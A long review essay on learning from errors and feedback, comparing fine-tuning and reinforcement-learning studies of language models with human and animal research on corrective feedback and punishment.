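Developers of self-driving cars have good reason to insert errors into training, because a program that has seen only correct driving has never seen how to get back from the edge of a lane. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (Wu, Kapur and colleagues, 2025) describes one such program that drifted on a real road until it straddled the lane boundary. Its developers fixed this by randomly shifting the camera position during training and teaching the program to steer back.

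Wu and colleagues tried the same fix on reasoning tasks. They fine-tuned three small language models, with 1 to 1.5 billion weights, on four-digit multiplication and four-by-four sudoku puzzles. In a fifth of the solutions, a program inserted a wrong step and the words "Ah! I made a mistake" before each of one to four correct steps. The researchers masked the wrong steps so that the models did not learn to produce them. For comparison, they trained another copy of each model on correct solutions only.

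To test the models, they cut a solution off right after its first error and let the model continue. Some of these errors came from the program that had made the training errors, and others were natural errors made by the twin. The models mostly recognised the program's errors and missed the natural ones. On sudoku, Qwen2.5 announced a mistake after 94 per cent of the program's errors but only 8 per cent of the natural ones. On multiplication, the figures for Gemma 3 were 83 and 20 per cent.

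Qwen2.5 did better on multiplication, where it still recognised 78 per cent of natural errors but corrected only 40 per cent. When a model flagged a mistake and then failed to correct it, it almost always repeated the same wrong step.

In multiplication, the models had trained on errors very much like the ones they missed, so a mismatch between the two doesn't seem to explain the misses. Wu and colleagues took 100 solutions in which each twin had gone wrong and ran the program that produced the training errors 10,000 times at the point of the error. It reproduced between 95 and 99 per cent of the twins' errors exactly.

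The key factor is probably where an error occurs. Suppose a model always gets 47 + 38 right but tends to drop the carry in 76 + 58 and writes 124. If a program inserts "47 + 38 = 75", the text differs from the model's calculation, which is an easy signal to learn. If the model itself writes "76 + 58 = 124", the text matches its calculation, so there is no such signal, and it calculates 124 again when asked to retry. A program that picks steps at random will put most of its errors where the model would have been right. This explanation fits the repeated mistakes, although the researchers do not settle on a mechanism.

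The training did raise accuracy on sudoku by roughly ten percentage points for two of the three models, though by less than five on multiplication. Wu and colleagues suggest that their results help explain why reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own attempts, has been so good at producing self-correction. The suggestion is reasonable, but they did not train a model with reinforcement learning for comparison. The models were also very small, and the result concerns fine-tuning, the stage at which Ye and colleagues had trouble teaching correction too.

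### Two results that seem to disagree

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, reached a much more encouraging conclusion about a similar kind of training. Tsui measured what he called the self-correction blind spot. A model might see the question "What is 1 + 1?" followed by "The answer is 3", either as part of a user's message or as the beginning of its own reply. The error is identical in the two cases. The blind spot is the proportion of its success that the model loses when the error stands in its own reply:

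blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in its own reply ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's message)

If a model reaches the right answer 80 per cent of the time after a user's error, but 20 per cent of the time after the same error in its own reply, its blind spot is 75 per cent. The average blind spot among 14 models without special training in reasoning was 64.5 per cent.

Tsui then fine-tuned one of them, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections. Its blind spot fell by 76 per cent on average, and on school mathematics problems it fell from 0.97 to 0.35. Over 98 per cent of the examples were not about mathematics, so the model had evidently picked up a general habit of going back over its text. Adding the word "Wait" after the error, with no training, reduced the blind spot by 89 per cent on average across the models, which shows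 that they already had the ability to correct these errors.

However, Tsui had planted the errors "in the model's own reply". He did this because a model that fails to correct a natural error may not know any better, whereas a model that corrects the planted error in a user's message clearly does. The 76 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence about natural errors. When Tsui put errors that models had made themselves in a user's message, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent of them. They may have been unable to correct the rest wherever the errors appeared.

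McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) report a less encouraging result in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*. They pushed models off topic by adding a fixed pattern to the models' internal activity, a technique called steering. When asked how to calculate a probability, a steered model might start talking about sitting and standing. Sometimes it stopped, wrote something like "wait, that's not right" and started again.

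They fine-tuned the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model on examples of this behaviour written by another model. The more of these examples the training mixture contained, the more often the steered model started again. The share of restarts that improved on the first attempt stayed flat, so the total number of successful recoveries rose only because the model restarted more often.

McKenzie and colleagues offer two explanations. The model may have learned to say that it was wrong without learning to do better, or the steering, which was still on, may have limited any second attempt. Another of their experiments makes the second explanation credible. A larger Llama model improved in about half of its restarts while they were steering it, and in about 95 per cent when they gave it the same off-topic beginnings without steering.

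The three studies measured different things, so their results don't conflict. To correct a mistake, a model has to stop, find the mistake and produce something better. McKenzie and colleagues counted how often models stopped, and found that training increased this. Tsui counted correct final answers after errors. The model could often fix those errors once it stopped, so stopping more often was nearly enough. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, the natural errors came from the weaknesses of an almost identical model, and the model tested was poor at both finding and repairing them.

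On this reading, examples of correction written by somebody else can teach a model to check its work, but they help much less with the mistakes it is most likely to make. A direct test would count how many of its own natural errors a model like Tsui's corrects before and after fine-tuning.

The blind spot has become less of a concern, because Tsui found little or none of it in reasoning models. Developers train these models to work through a problem at length before answering, and the training often includes reinforcement learning on the models' own attempts.

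Evidence from both people and models favours learning from one's own errors, but for different reasons. People seem to gain from having searched for an answer, while a model gains nothing from the search itself and benefits because its own errors are the ones it will meet again. The advice to use the learner's own errors therefore applies partly to models, and a trainer should rely on the machine evidence for it.

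Following the advice takes a lot of work, because somebody or something has to find each natural error and supply the correct step. Wu and colleagues tried to avoid this work by prompting a language model to insert realistic mistakes. The inserted mistakes were often labeled as mistakes in the text, or were ones that nobody would make.

### Wrong answers with plausible reasoning

Errors also serve as examples of what to avoid. In direct preference optimisation, a model trains on pairs of answers to the same question, and each update raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. The trainer has to choose the worse answers, and some wrong answers are so bad that the model may learn little from telling them apart from good ones.

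Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, therefore trained a separate model to be convincingly wrong. A well-formatted wrong answer received a reward of at least 1, with a bonus if other models judged the reasoning to be good. A correct answer received only a small bonus. A badly formatted answer received −1, so that the model could not make its answers count as wrong just by garbling them. They then used the model's output as the worse answers when training three other models that had already been through reinforcement learning.

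The average scores on seven benchmarks, mostly in mathematics, were as follows:

| Model | Reinforcement learning only | Plus ordinary wrong answers | Plus plausible wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights | 39.43 | 38.86 | 39.89 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion weights | 32.14 | 28.28 | 32.69 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 24.53 | 24.01 | 24.77 |

The gains over reinforcement learning alone are between 0.24 and 0.55 points. The abstract gives an average improvement of 2.03 per cent, which these figures don't support in either absolute or relative terms. Di and colleagues point to a rise from 11.00 to 14.67 on one set of 30 competition problems, but this is only about one more correct answer per run.

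The damage from ordinary wrong answers is more striking, at least for the smallest model, which lost almost four points. Plausible wrong answers were clearly better for that model. They came from a different model than the one being trained, so for this purpose an error doesn't have to be the learner's own, perhaps because the model isn't learning to notice and repair it.

Di and colleagues say that human learning inspired their method, since people make real progress by dealing with errors that look plausible. They cite a theory of a brain signal that follows errors, but that theory does not compare plausible mistakes with silly ones. The finding that wrong guesses help most when they are related to the answer would be closer human evidence, as would Yap's poster. But a person in those experiments is trying to remember one word, while the model is learning to prefer one long solution to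 another. The human findings may have suggested a good idea, but they are not evidence that it works in models.

### Where the 85 per cent rule comes from

The trainer can set the number of errors when a program writes them. Ye and colleagues used error rates of up to one half, and McKenzie and colleagues varied the share of correction examples from 10 to 90 per cent. But if the learner makes the errors, the trainer can only choose how hard the task is and see how often the learner fails.

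A popular answer is that a learner should succeed about 85 per cent of the time. The figure comes from *The Eighty Five Percent Rule for optimal learning* (Robert Wilson, Amitai Shenhav, Mark Straccia and Jonathan Cohen, 2019), which derives it mathematically for a particular kind of learner.

Suppose a learner has to say whether a cloud of dots is drifting left or right. The drift has a strength d, so a large d makes the task easy. The learner perceives the drift with some random noise, which follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Let b stand for the learner's precision, which is 1 divided by the spread of the noise. The learner answers wrongly whenever the noise outweighs the drift, and this happens with probability

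error rate = Φ(−b × d)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. If there is no drift, the error rate is Φ(0), or 50 per cent, which is pure guessing.

Learning means increasing b. Wilson and colleagues assume that the learner does this by gradient descent, so that b grows in proportion to how steeply the error rate falls as b increases. That slope is

speed of learning ∝ d × φ(b × d)

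where φ is the height of the bell curve. The two factors pull in opposite directions. If the drift is very weak, d is close to zero, and a bit more precision hardly reduces the errors. If the drift is very strong, φ is close to zero, because the learner makes almost no errors that more precision could remove.

The best difficulty is the d at which the speed stops rising. The derivative of the speed with respect to d is φ(b × d) × (1 − b²d²), which is zero when b × d = 1, so the drift should be as strong as the typical noise. The error rate is then Φ(−1), or about 15.87 per cent. As the learner improves, b rises, and the trainer has to weaken the drift to keep the error rate the same.

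This number depends on several assumptions. The task has two possible answers, so guessing gives 50 per cent. The learner has only one thing to improve and does so by gradient descent, and the trainer can adjust the difficulty smoothly. The noise follows a normal distribution. With Laplace or Cauchy noise, the best error rate would be about 18 or 25 per cent respectively. Wilson and colleagues checked their rule in simulations of artificial neural networks and of a model of how monkeys learn to judge motion. They did not test it on people, although it has been quoted as a fact about how pupils learn.

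### What a group of attempts can teach

Reinforcement learning with groups of attempts leads to a different number. When all the answers in a group are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero, so a problem can teach the model something only if the group is mixed. If each of 8 attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance of a mixed group is

1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

because p⁸ is the chance that all eight succeed and (1 − p)⁸ the chance that all eight fail.

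The size of the advantages also matters. If the advantages are not divided by the standard deviation, their average square is proportional to p × (1 − p), the variance of the reward. The table compares both quantities with the speed of learning in the two-choice task. Each of the last two columns is relative to its own highest value.

| Success rate | Chance that 8 attempts are mixed | Variance of the reward | Speed of learning in the two-choice task |
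|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.19 | below chance |
| 0.15 | 0.73 | 0.51 | below chance |
| 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| 0.95 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.70 |

A success rate of 50 per cent is the best choice for training a language model on open-ended mathematics problems but the worst in the two-choice task, where a learner who is right half the time is guessing. A model that succeeds in half of its attempts at an open-ended problem is not guessing, since there are countless wrong answers. It has good solutions to reinforce and bad ones to compare them with.

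The 85 per cent rule therefore does not apply directly to this kind of training. Its more general lesson, that a task should be neither too easy nor too hard, holds in both cases, but the best level of difficulty has to be worked out separately for each method.

A 50 per cent success rate is only a rough target. If the trainer keeps the division by the standard deviation, every mixed group has the same average squared advantage, and only the chance of a mixed group matters. That chance changes little across middling success rates, so 0.7 is almost as good as 0.5. More attempts per problem widen this range. At a success rate of 0.05, a group of 8 is mixed about a third of the time, but a group of 64 is mixed 96 per cent of the time. A trainer with enough computing power can therefore use problems that would be a waste of time with small groups.

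These formulas don't measure how useful a problem is. They treat two problems with a success rate of 0.5 as equal, even if the model fails half the time on one because it is learning a new method and on the other because it makes slips in long sums.

### Choosing problems by difficulty

The simplest way to use the arithmetic is to discard groups that are not mixed. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a widely used recipe for reinforcement learning, keeps sampling problems until it has a full batch in which each group contains at least one success and one failure. *DAPO* added this step last, after several other changes, and the model's score on a set of competition problems rose from 42 to 50 per cent. That was the largest gain from any of the changes, though it might have been different if they had been added in another order.

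In *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025) trained models only on problems that the model currently solved at an intermediate rate. This did better on average than training without a filter, as would be expected, because the reward varies most on these problems.

*Hard Examples Are All You Need* (Pikus, Tiwari and Ye, 2025) seems to contradict this. It compared easy, medium, hard and random selections of the same size, and the models gained most from the hardest tenth of the problems, those they had failed most often at the start. The results differ because Pikus and colleagues chose their problems once, before training, while Bae and colleagues measured the success rate again as training went on and could replace a problem once it had become too easy. In a fixed selection, the model soon always solves the medium problems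 and learns nothing more from them. Hard problems become medium as the model improves, so they go on producing mixed groups for longer.

A trainer who can keep measuring how hard problems are for the model during training should choose problems of medium difficulty. One who has to choose a fixed set in advance should pick problems that look too hard, as long as the model sometimes solves them.

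## Saying that it was wrong, giving the answer, or explaining why

After a learner makes a mistake, the trainer can say that the answer was wrong, give the right answer, or explain the error. Saying that it was wrong takes little work, because a checker only has to compare two answers. Corrective feedback also has to show the learner the right answer, and an explanation requires somebody to know where the learner went wrong. People often learn nothing from being told only that they were wrong, but training language models on this kind of feedback has worked remarkably well, and researchers have only recently found good ways to train them on anything richer.

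### A verdict or the answer

For *When Does Feedback Facilitate Learning of Words?* (2005), Pashler, Cepeda and colleagues taught 258 people 20 words of Luganda, a language spoken in Uganda, such as "leero" ("today"). People saw each word with its translation twice, for six seconds each time, and then took two tests in which they typed the English word. For five seconds after each answer, one group saw the right answer, another saw "correct" or "incorrect", and a third saw a blank screen. A fourth group went straight on, and a fifth took no tests that day. A week later, everyone took a final test without feedback.

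Only the people who saw the right answers improved between the first test and the second. Those who were told only whether their answers were right did slightly worse the second time. Showing the right answer after an error raised recall of those words a week later to nearly six times the level with no feedback, an increase of 494 per cent. The increase is so large partly because the people given no feedback remembered so little. They must have recalled fewer than 17 per cent of the words, since nearly six times their score can't exceed 100 per cent. Telling people only whether they were right worked no better than giving no feedback, and a second experiment with obscure facts showed much the same pattern.

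Feedback of any kind made little difference after correct answers. This fits the delta rule, since a right answer leaves little error to correct. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians’ medical expertise* suggests a simpler explanation, that feedback may help just by giving people another look at the right information. Another look did little to help people who had already answered correctly, which may count against this explanation, although someone who has just recalled a word may have little to gain from seeing it again.

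A verdict helps so little here because it leaves too many possible answers. Someone who learns that "leero" doesn't mean "house" could still guess any other English word. In *Using verification feedback to correct errors made on a multiple-choice test*, Marsh, Lozito and colleagues (2012) reasoned that a verdict should be more useful when there are only a few options. They gave 48 students general knowledge questions with two, three or four options, and later asked the same questions without options.

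Students corrected 8 per cent of their errors when they had received no feedback, 28 per cent after being told they were wrong and 53 per cent after seeing the answer. As expected, being told they were wrong helped more when there were fewer options, with students correcting 36 per cent of their errors on two-option questions and 17 per cent on four-option questions.

Students who had to choose again after getting a two-option question wrong chose correctly 96 per cent of the time. Even so, on the later test, students corrected 36 per cent of their errors when they had only been told they were wrong, compared with 52 per cent when they had been given the answer. Marsh and colleagues suggest that people who work out the correction for themselves may later confuse it with their first choice, because they arrived at both in the same way.

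Being told "correct" also helped students more in this experiment than in the Luganda one. Students later reproduced about 75 per cent of their right choices if they had received feedback, and 61 per cent if they hadn't. Many of those choices were probably guesses, and a student who guesses right learns something from being told so.

### When feedback lowers performance

In a 1996 meta-analysis of 607 effect sizes, Avraham Kluger and Angelo DeNisi found that feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations on average, but lowered it in more than a third of the comparisons.

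Chance must account for some of those negative results, but probably not most of them. The comparisons averaged about 39 observations each. If the true benefit were always 0.41, roughly one in ten comparisons of that size would still come out negative, but a third did. Marsh and colleagues cite a 1991 meta-analysis in which the effects ranged from −1.0 to 1.5 standard deviations.

Butler, Karpicke and Roediger (2007) cite both meta-analyses for the conclusion that the benefit of feedback depends largely on whether it contains the right answer. Kluger and DeNisi's own account emphasised attention, because feedback that makes people think about themselves and how they are doing can distract them from the task. Feedback can also harm a model, but for other reasons, since nothing in a weight update corresponds to being distracted by one's self-image. The figure of a third is therefore not an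 estimate of how often feedback will harm a model.

### Explaining the answer and refuting the error

Learners might gain even more from a reason than from the right answer alone. *Implications of Cognitive Science Research for Mathematics Education* (Siegler, 2003) describes a 1995 experiment in which Robert Siegler tested this with five-year-olds who did not yet understand that spreading out a row of objects doesn't change how many there are. Some children answered a question, heard the right answer from the experimenter, and then had to respond to "How do you think I knew that?" They learned more than children who explained their own reasoning or only received feedback.

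In a later experiment on equations, Siegler asked some children to explain both why right answers were right and why wrong ones were wrong. These children learned more than those who explained only the right answers, and they did much better on problems that looked different from the ones they had practised.

Explaining takes time, though. In *Is Self-Explanation Worth the Time?*, McEldoon, Durkin and Rittle-Johnson (2012) point out that most such experiments gave both groups the same number of problems, so the group that explained also spent longer on them. When they gave another group extra problems to make up the time, the advantage of explaining was smaller and appeared on only some measures. A teacher with a fixed amount of time should therefore expect less from explanations than the early experiments suggest.

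Refutation texts state a common misconception, say that it is wrong and then explain the correct view. Mason and Geller, in *Overcoming Science Misconceptions* (2025), compared them with ordinary expository texts that gave the same explanation but did not say that the misconception was wrong. The 95 students in the experiment read three texts of each kind and judged the truth of the misconceptions before reading, straight afterwards and two weeks later.

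| Share of misconceptions that students judged true | Before reading | Straight afterwards | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refutation text | 61% | 21% | 29% |
| Expository text | 66% | 40% | 45% |

Students who read the refutation still had an advantage after two weeks, although it had shrunk slightly. The texts were otherwise almost identical, so the advantage came from one or two sentences about the error. But the test favored these students. It required them to judge whether a statement was true, and they had already been told outright that it was false, which they could remember without understanding the science.

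A 2015 experiment by Mariëtte van Loon and colleagues gives some reason for this suspicion. They gave science texts to 114 eighth-grade pupils and found that refutations helped with misconceptions the pupils had held confidently. The benefit was clearer on true-or-false questions than on questions the pupils answered in their own words.

Drawing attention to an error does not always help. In *Don't make the same mistake twice*, a dissertation on children's mathematics, children corrected fewer errors when they saw their old mistakes along with the right answers than when they studied the right answers alone. But *Learning from errors versus explicit instruction* (Metcalfe, Xu and colleagues, 2024) found that students preparing for an important test learned more from discussing their errors and the reasons for them than from teaching focused on the correct solution.

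The two results are compatible if finding out why the error was wrong helps people, while a bare reminder only repeats the error. Nobody has compared all these methods in one experiment, so this is a guess. The evidence that people need the right answer is much stronger than the evidence about what else to tell them.

### Why a verdict can be enough for a model

A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one indicates only whether the answer was right. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, call this reward "an unreasonably uninformative source" given how successful reinforcement learning has been. It carries at most one bit of information about an answer that may be thousands of tokens long.

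It can be enough because the model tries each question many times and often gives the right answer some probability from the start. The model that gives Sydney a probability of 0.6 and Canberra 0.3 has a 94 per cent chance (1 − 0.7⁸) of answering Canberra at least once in eight tries. Once the checker has scored that answer 1, training can raise its probability. Nobody needs to supply the right answer, because the model has already written it. Training on penalties alone can work for a similar reason, since some of the probability taken from wrong answers goes to right ones.

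If the model gives the right answer a probability of 1 in 10,000, eight attempts will include it about 0.08 per cent of the time. In nearly every group, all eight attempts fail and the model learns nothing from it. A person who has forgotten what "leero" means and hears only that "house" is wrong is in roughly the same position.

Much of the contrast between people and models therefore comes from the task. Marsh's students also learned from being told whether they were right when they could find the right answer themselves, and confirming a lucky guess helped them remember it, which is close to what reinforcement learning does. But a model has the advantage that each of its eight attempts starts afresh from the question, so the attempts can differ. A person who had to answer the same question eight times in a row would probably repeat the first answer or run out of ideas.

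The finding in people partly applies to language models. A trainer can rely on right-or-wrong feedback for questions the model sometimes gets right, but needs more informative feedback for questions it almost never gets right. Even when right-or-wrong feedback works, it gives the whole answer a single score, which doesn't solve the credit assignment problem of working out which parts made the answer right or wrong.

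### Turning an error message into a training signal

When a program fails, it usually gives some information about why. For example, it may report that it divided by zero on line 73 and show the input that caused the error. Ordinary reinforcement learning reduces all this to a reward of zero. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, January 2026) introduced self-distillation policy optimisation, a method that uses the error message. Distillation means training one model to match another model's probabilities. Here, a model without the feedback in its input is trained to match the probabilities it gives when the feedback is included.

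1. The model writes several answers to a question, as in ordinary reinforcement learning.
2. A program runs the answers and records any error messages or failed tests.
3. The training software puts this feedback into the model's input, after the question. If another attempt at the same question succeeded, it can add that solution too.
4. The model now goes through its original answer again, token by token. It does not write a new one. At each position, the software records the probabilities that the model gives to the possible next tokens now that the feedback is in its input.
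5. Training adjusts the weights so that the model's probabilities without the feedback move towards the ones it gave with the feedback.

Each possible token gets its own advantage:

advantage = log(probability with feedback ÷ probability without feedback)

Hübotter and colleagues illustrate this with a request for a Python function that returns all the numbers from 1 to n. The model wrote "range(1, n + 1)", which includes n, and the feedback was "Don't include n." Suppose that after "n" the model had given the plus sign a probability of 0.9 and a closing bracket 0.05. With the feedback in its input, it gives them 0.1 and 0.85. The plus sign's advantage is log(0.1 ÷ 0.9), or about −2.2, and the bracket's is log(0.85 ÷ 0.05), or about 2.8. The word "return" earlier in the answer was fine, so its probability hardly changes and its advantage is close to zero.

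The signal therefore shows where the answer went wrong and what should have been there instead. In the terms of the reaching experiments, the model now gets a directional error instead of a score. But the direction comes from the model's reading of the feedback, so it will be wrong if the model misreads the feedback.

Before training, a Qwen3 model with 8 billion weights solved 27.9 per cent of LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 contest-style programming problems. It solved 41.2 per cent after training with an improved form of group relative policy optimisation, and 48.8 per cent when trained with self-distillation instead. Self-distillation reached 41.2 per cent with a quarter as many attempts as the other method.

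Some of this gain came from the extra information and some from applying it token by token. Hübotter and colleagues separated the two by averaging the advantages over each answer, so every token in an answer again received the same number. This version still beat ordinary reinforcement learning, but by less than the full method did.

They also varied what the model had in its input when it rescored its answer:

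| Feedback in the input | Accuracy within 60 training steps (%) |
|---|---|
| Error message or test result | 39.9 |
| A correct solution by the same model | 42.6 |
| Both | 48.3 |
| Both, plus the failed attempt | 44.5 |

The error message alone was no better than ordinary reinforcement learning, which reached 41.2 per cent in a somewhat longer run. Most of the improvement appeared only when the model had both the error message and a working solution. This is a little like the human evidence, in which explanations help most when given with the right answer, though the mechanism is very different.

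Adding the failed attempt to the input made things worse. Before any training, 30 per cent of the new programs the model wrote from that input produced the same result as the failed attempt, compared with 10 per cent when the attempt was left out. This resembles the case of the children who learned less after reminders of their mistakes, but nothing shows that the two effects have the same cause.

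Among the Qwen3 models, self-distillation was slightly better than ordinary reinforcement learning for small models and substantially better for large ones. It did worse with an older model of 1.5 billion weights, probably because a small model makes poor use of feedback in its input, so the target it trains towards is also poor.

Feedback that withholds the answer may likewise help pupils only if they can work it out themselves. Marsh and colleagues describe a 1976 experiment by G. S. Hanna in which being told only whether an answer was right or wrong worked best for the most able pupils, while the weakest learned most when they could keep choosing until they found the answer.

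Another weakness of the method is that the same weights produce both the answers and the targets, so the targets move as training goes on. When nothing slowed that movement, accuracy peaked at 36.1 per cent and training eventually broke down. Freezing the version of the model that produced the targets, or updating it slowly, prevented the breakdown.

On science questions and tool use, where the only feedback was a successful attempt by the same model, self-distillation averaged 70.2 per cent and ordinary reinforcement learning averaged 66.6 per cent. Ordinary reinforcement learning was still ahead in three of the ten comparisons after five hours of training.

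Error messages are most valuable on questions the model has never solved. Hübotter and colleagues chose programming problems so hard that the model had less than a 3 per cent chance of solving them in 64 attempts, then trained it on one problem at a time using its error messages. The model found solutions in about a third as many attempts as repeated sampling needed. Telling it only whether each attempt was right or wrong could not have helped, because that gives no signal until the first success, when the problem is already solved.

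### Using a comment and learning from it

A person who improves an essay after reading a teacher's comments may still make the same mistakes in the next one. Song and colleagues found much the same with language models. They had a model answer a question, receive a written critique from another model and try again. Training the model on both attempts with ordinary reinforcement learning improved the second attempts but hardly improved the first. This matters because users usually want a good answer the first time, when the model has no critique to work from.

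They solved this by training the model to give the improved second answer when shown only the original question. The model writes a new answer and learns from that, whereas self-distillation policy optimisation rescores the old one.

The choice of baseline affected how much the model learned from the critiques. Suppose two of eight first attempts are correct and, after good critiques, all eight second attempts are correct. If the baseline is the average reward of the second attempts, it equals 1 and every advantage is zero. With this baseline, the model learns less from the critiques as they get better. Song and colleagues instead used the average reward of the first attempts, which is 0.25 in this example, so each correct second attempt has an advantage of 0.75.

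They also trained the model to predict the critique, which gives it a target for every token even when the second attempt fails. Both methods did better than ordinary reinforcement learning on reasoning puzzles, competition mathematics and creative writing.

All these methods depend on the model using feedback in its input well, but models do so only up to a point. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Friction*, gave models up to ten attempts at each problem. After each failure, the model received either a verdict or an explanation, written by another model that had the correct answer but was not allowed to reveal it. No weights changed, so the experiment tested only in-context learning.

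Explanations helped a great deal. On 30 competition mathematics problems, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3 per cent with explanations from the stronger model, 26.7 points, or eight problems, more than with verdicts. But all the models levelled off below the accuracy they would have reached if they had used all the sound feedback. On these problems, even the best models ended 15 to 25 per cent below that level.

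Trying each option in turn would solve any four-option multiple-choice question within four attempts, but the models often went back to the same one or two options, even after feedback that these were wrong. Most of Marsh's students had no trouble switching when there were two options. Jiang and colleagues ruled out several explanations for the models' repetition, including overconfidence, but did not find the cause. The models they tested date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may do better.

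This kind of friction limits what self-distillation can teach a model. If an explanation in the input doesn't change the model's probabilities, self-distillation has nothing to transfer to the weights.

### Models as stand-ins for human learners

*Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?* (Liu, Schweitzer and Fourtassi, 2026) examines what children could learn from their parents' reactions. Parents rarely correct grammar, but they say things like "huh?" or "that's amazing!" They also reuse a child's sentence pattern, as when a child says "I eat" and a parent replies "Mommy eats too". Researchers can't ethically give a child only one kind of reaction for years, so Liu and colleagues used small language models instead of children.

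They first trained the models on up to 10 million words of speech to children. They then used transcripts of real conversations to build programs that predicted how a caregiver would react to a sentence, and used the predictions as rewards. The table shows the change in the probability that a sentence was grammatical, for models trained on 10 million words.

| Caregiver's reaction | Change (percentage points) |
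|---|---|
| Reusing the child's sentence pattern | +6.0 |
| Asking for clarification | +3.1 |
| Acknowledging, as with "okay" | +1.7 (not significant) |
| Showing positive emotion | −3.1 |
| Staying on the child's topic | −6.1 |

A parent's reaction apparently helps if it tends to follow grammatical sentences, whether or not the parent means to teach. Rewarding the models when the parent stayed on topic may have done harm because parents also stay on topic when they rephrase a child's mistake. None of the rewards reliably made the models better at preferring a grammatical sentence to a nearly identical ungrammatical one, so the models may have learned to produce safer sentences without learning much new grammar.

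Liu and colleagues did not test children, and their method turns every reaction into a single number. A child who hears "Mommy eats too" hears a correct sentence as well as a sign of approval, but the model receives only the approval. The study therefore shows what a learner could get from the approval or disapproval implied by a parent's reply, but not what children learn from the words themselves.

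In the other study, *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), 102 adults learned an artificial language over seven days. They judged whether sentences were grammatical and received feedback on each judgement, and the researchers scanned their brains on the first day. Small models with the same architecture also learned the language, one by predicting the next token, another from the correct judgements, and a third from rewards.

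Yang and colleagues then compared activity patterns inside the models with those in the brain scans. The prediction model best matched the patterns that learners had in common, even though the learners were learning from feedback. The model that learned from correct judgements was more useful for predicting which people would do well on new sentences on day seven. The reward model did not significantly help with either.

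The experiment can't show that people learn from corrections and not from rewards. Everybody received the same kind of feedback, so it didn't compare the effects of different kinds. There were also only two possible judgements, so telling people whether they were right gave them the same information as telling them the correct answer. And a resemblance between a model's internal patterns and a brain scan doesn't establish that the model and the brain learned in the same way.

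## What punishment does to people and animals

Thorndike studied how cats escaped from puzzle boxes by trial and error. His law of effect originally held that a response becomes more firmly connected with a situation if it brings satisfaction, and less firmly connected if it brings discomfort. Postman (1947), in *The History and Present Status of the Law of Effect*, summarizes this as "success stamps in and failure stamps out". Thorndike gave up the part about discomfort around 1932, partly for reasons that later turned out to be poor.

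### Why "wrong" seemed to do nothing

Thorndike compared the effects of reward and punishment, the two halves of his law, in animals and in people. Hearst (1999), in *After the Puzzle Boxes*, describes a typical experiment with chicks, which could enter any of three alleys. One led to a minute in a large compartment with grain and other chicks. The other two led to 30 seconds alone in a small space. Reward made the chicks more likely to repeat a choice, but punishment made little or no difference.

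In the human version, people answered each word in a long list with a number or another word, and the experimenter said "right" or "wrong" after each answer. When the words came up again, people tended to repeat the answers called "right", but they seemed no less likely to repeat the ones called "wrong". Thorndike concluded that punishment worked only indirectly, if at all. It might make behaviour more variable, so that a better response eventually appeared and was rewarded.

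The comparison wasn't fair, because half a minute alone is a weak punishment to compare with a minute of food and company. Thorndike's son Robert, who ran many of the trials, also recalled that chicks were often reluctant to enter any alley straight after a punishment. Thorndike didn't count those trials, so he left out one of the main effects of punishment, which is to make a learner stop trying.

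The human experiments had a statistical flaw. Thorndike assumed that people choosing among five possible answers would repeat an answer 20 per cent of the time by chance, but people have favourite answers, which they repeat more often. Suppose they would repeat an answer 40 per cent of the time with no feedback and 30 per cent of the time after hearing "wrong". Hearing "wrong" has weakened the answer, but Thorndike's 20 per cent baseline would make it seem to have strengthened it. Postman reports that researchers who measured how often people repeated answers without feedback found that "wrong" weakened answers about as much as "right" strengthened them. Thorndike's own group did not find this, even after allowing for favourites.

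The effect also depended on how strong the answer was initially. J. M. Stephens found that "wrong" markedly weakened strong associations but not weak ones, while "right" strengthened weak ones the most. The delta rule predicts this pattern, since an answer people rarely give can't become much rarer.

Postman doubts that "wrong" was a punishment. The tasks were arbitrary, so a mistake didn't reflect on anybody's intelligence, and "wrong" may have been only a signal to try another guess. It was also a poor signal, as it was for the people learning Luganda, because there were several wrong answers for each right one. Much of the asymmetry Thorndike found therefore came from the information in the two words, and his experiments showed little about what happens when a mistake hurts.

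### Why punished responses came back

Skinner agreed with Thorndike at first. In an experiment published in 1938, he stopped rewarding rats for pressing a lever and had the lever slap their paws for a short time. They pressed less while the slaps lasted and made up for it afterwards. The slaps were mild, so his student William Estes wanted to know whether a stronger punishment would work better.

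Estes (1967), in *Outline of a Theory of Punishment*, revisits experiments he published in 1944. Rats learned to press a bar for food, and then the food stopped. During the first 40 minutes without food, some of the rats received an electric shock for every press. The shocks reliably suppressed pressing, and more intense or prolonged shocks suppressed it more strongly and for longer. But over the next four days, with no shocks, the punished rats began pressing more again while the unpunished ones pressed less and less. Punished rats with the same amount of training as the unpunished ones eventually caught up with them. The shocks had suppressed the habit without weakening it any faster than the lack of food did.

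Two further experiments suggested why. In the first, Estes gave shocks at times unrelated to what the rats were doing, and these suppressed pressing in much the same way. In the second, he punished rats for ten minutes, then put some of them back in the box for two hours with the bar removed and no shocks. When the bar returned, these rats recovered much faster than the others. They couldn't have learned anything new about pressing, only that the box was now safe. Estes concluded that a large part of the effect was fear of the surroundings, which interrupts whatever an animal is doing for food.

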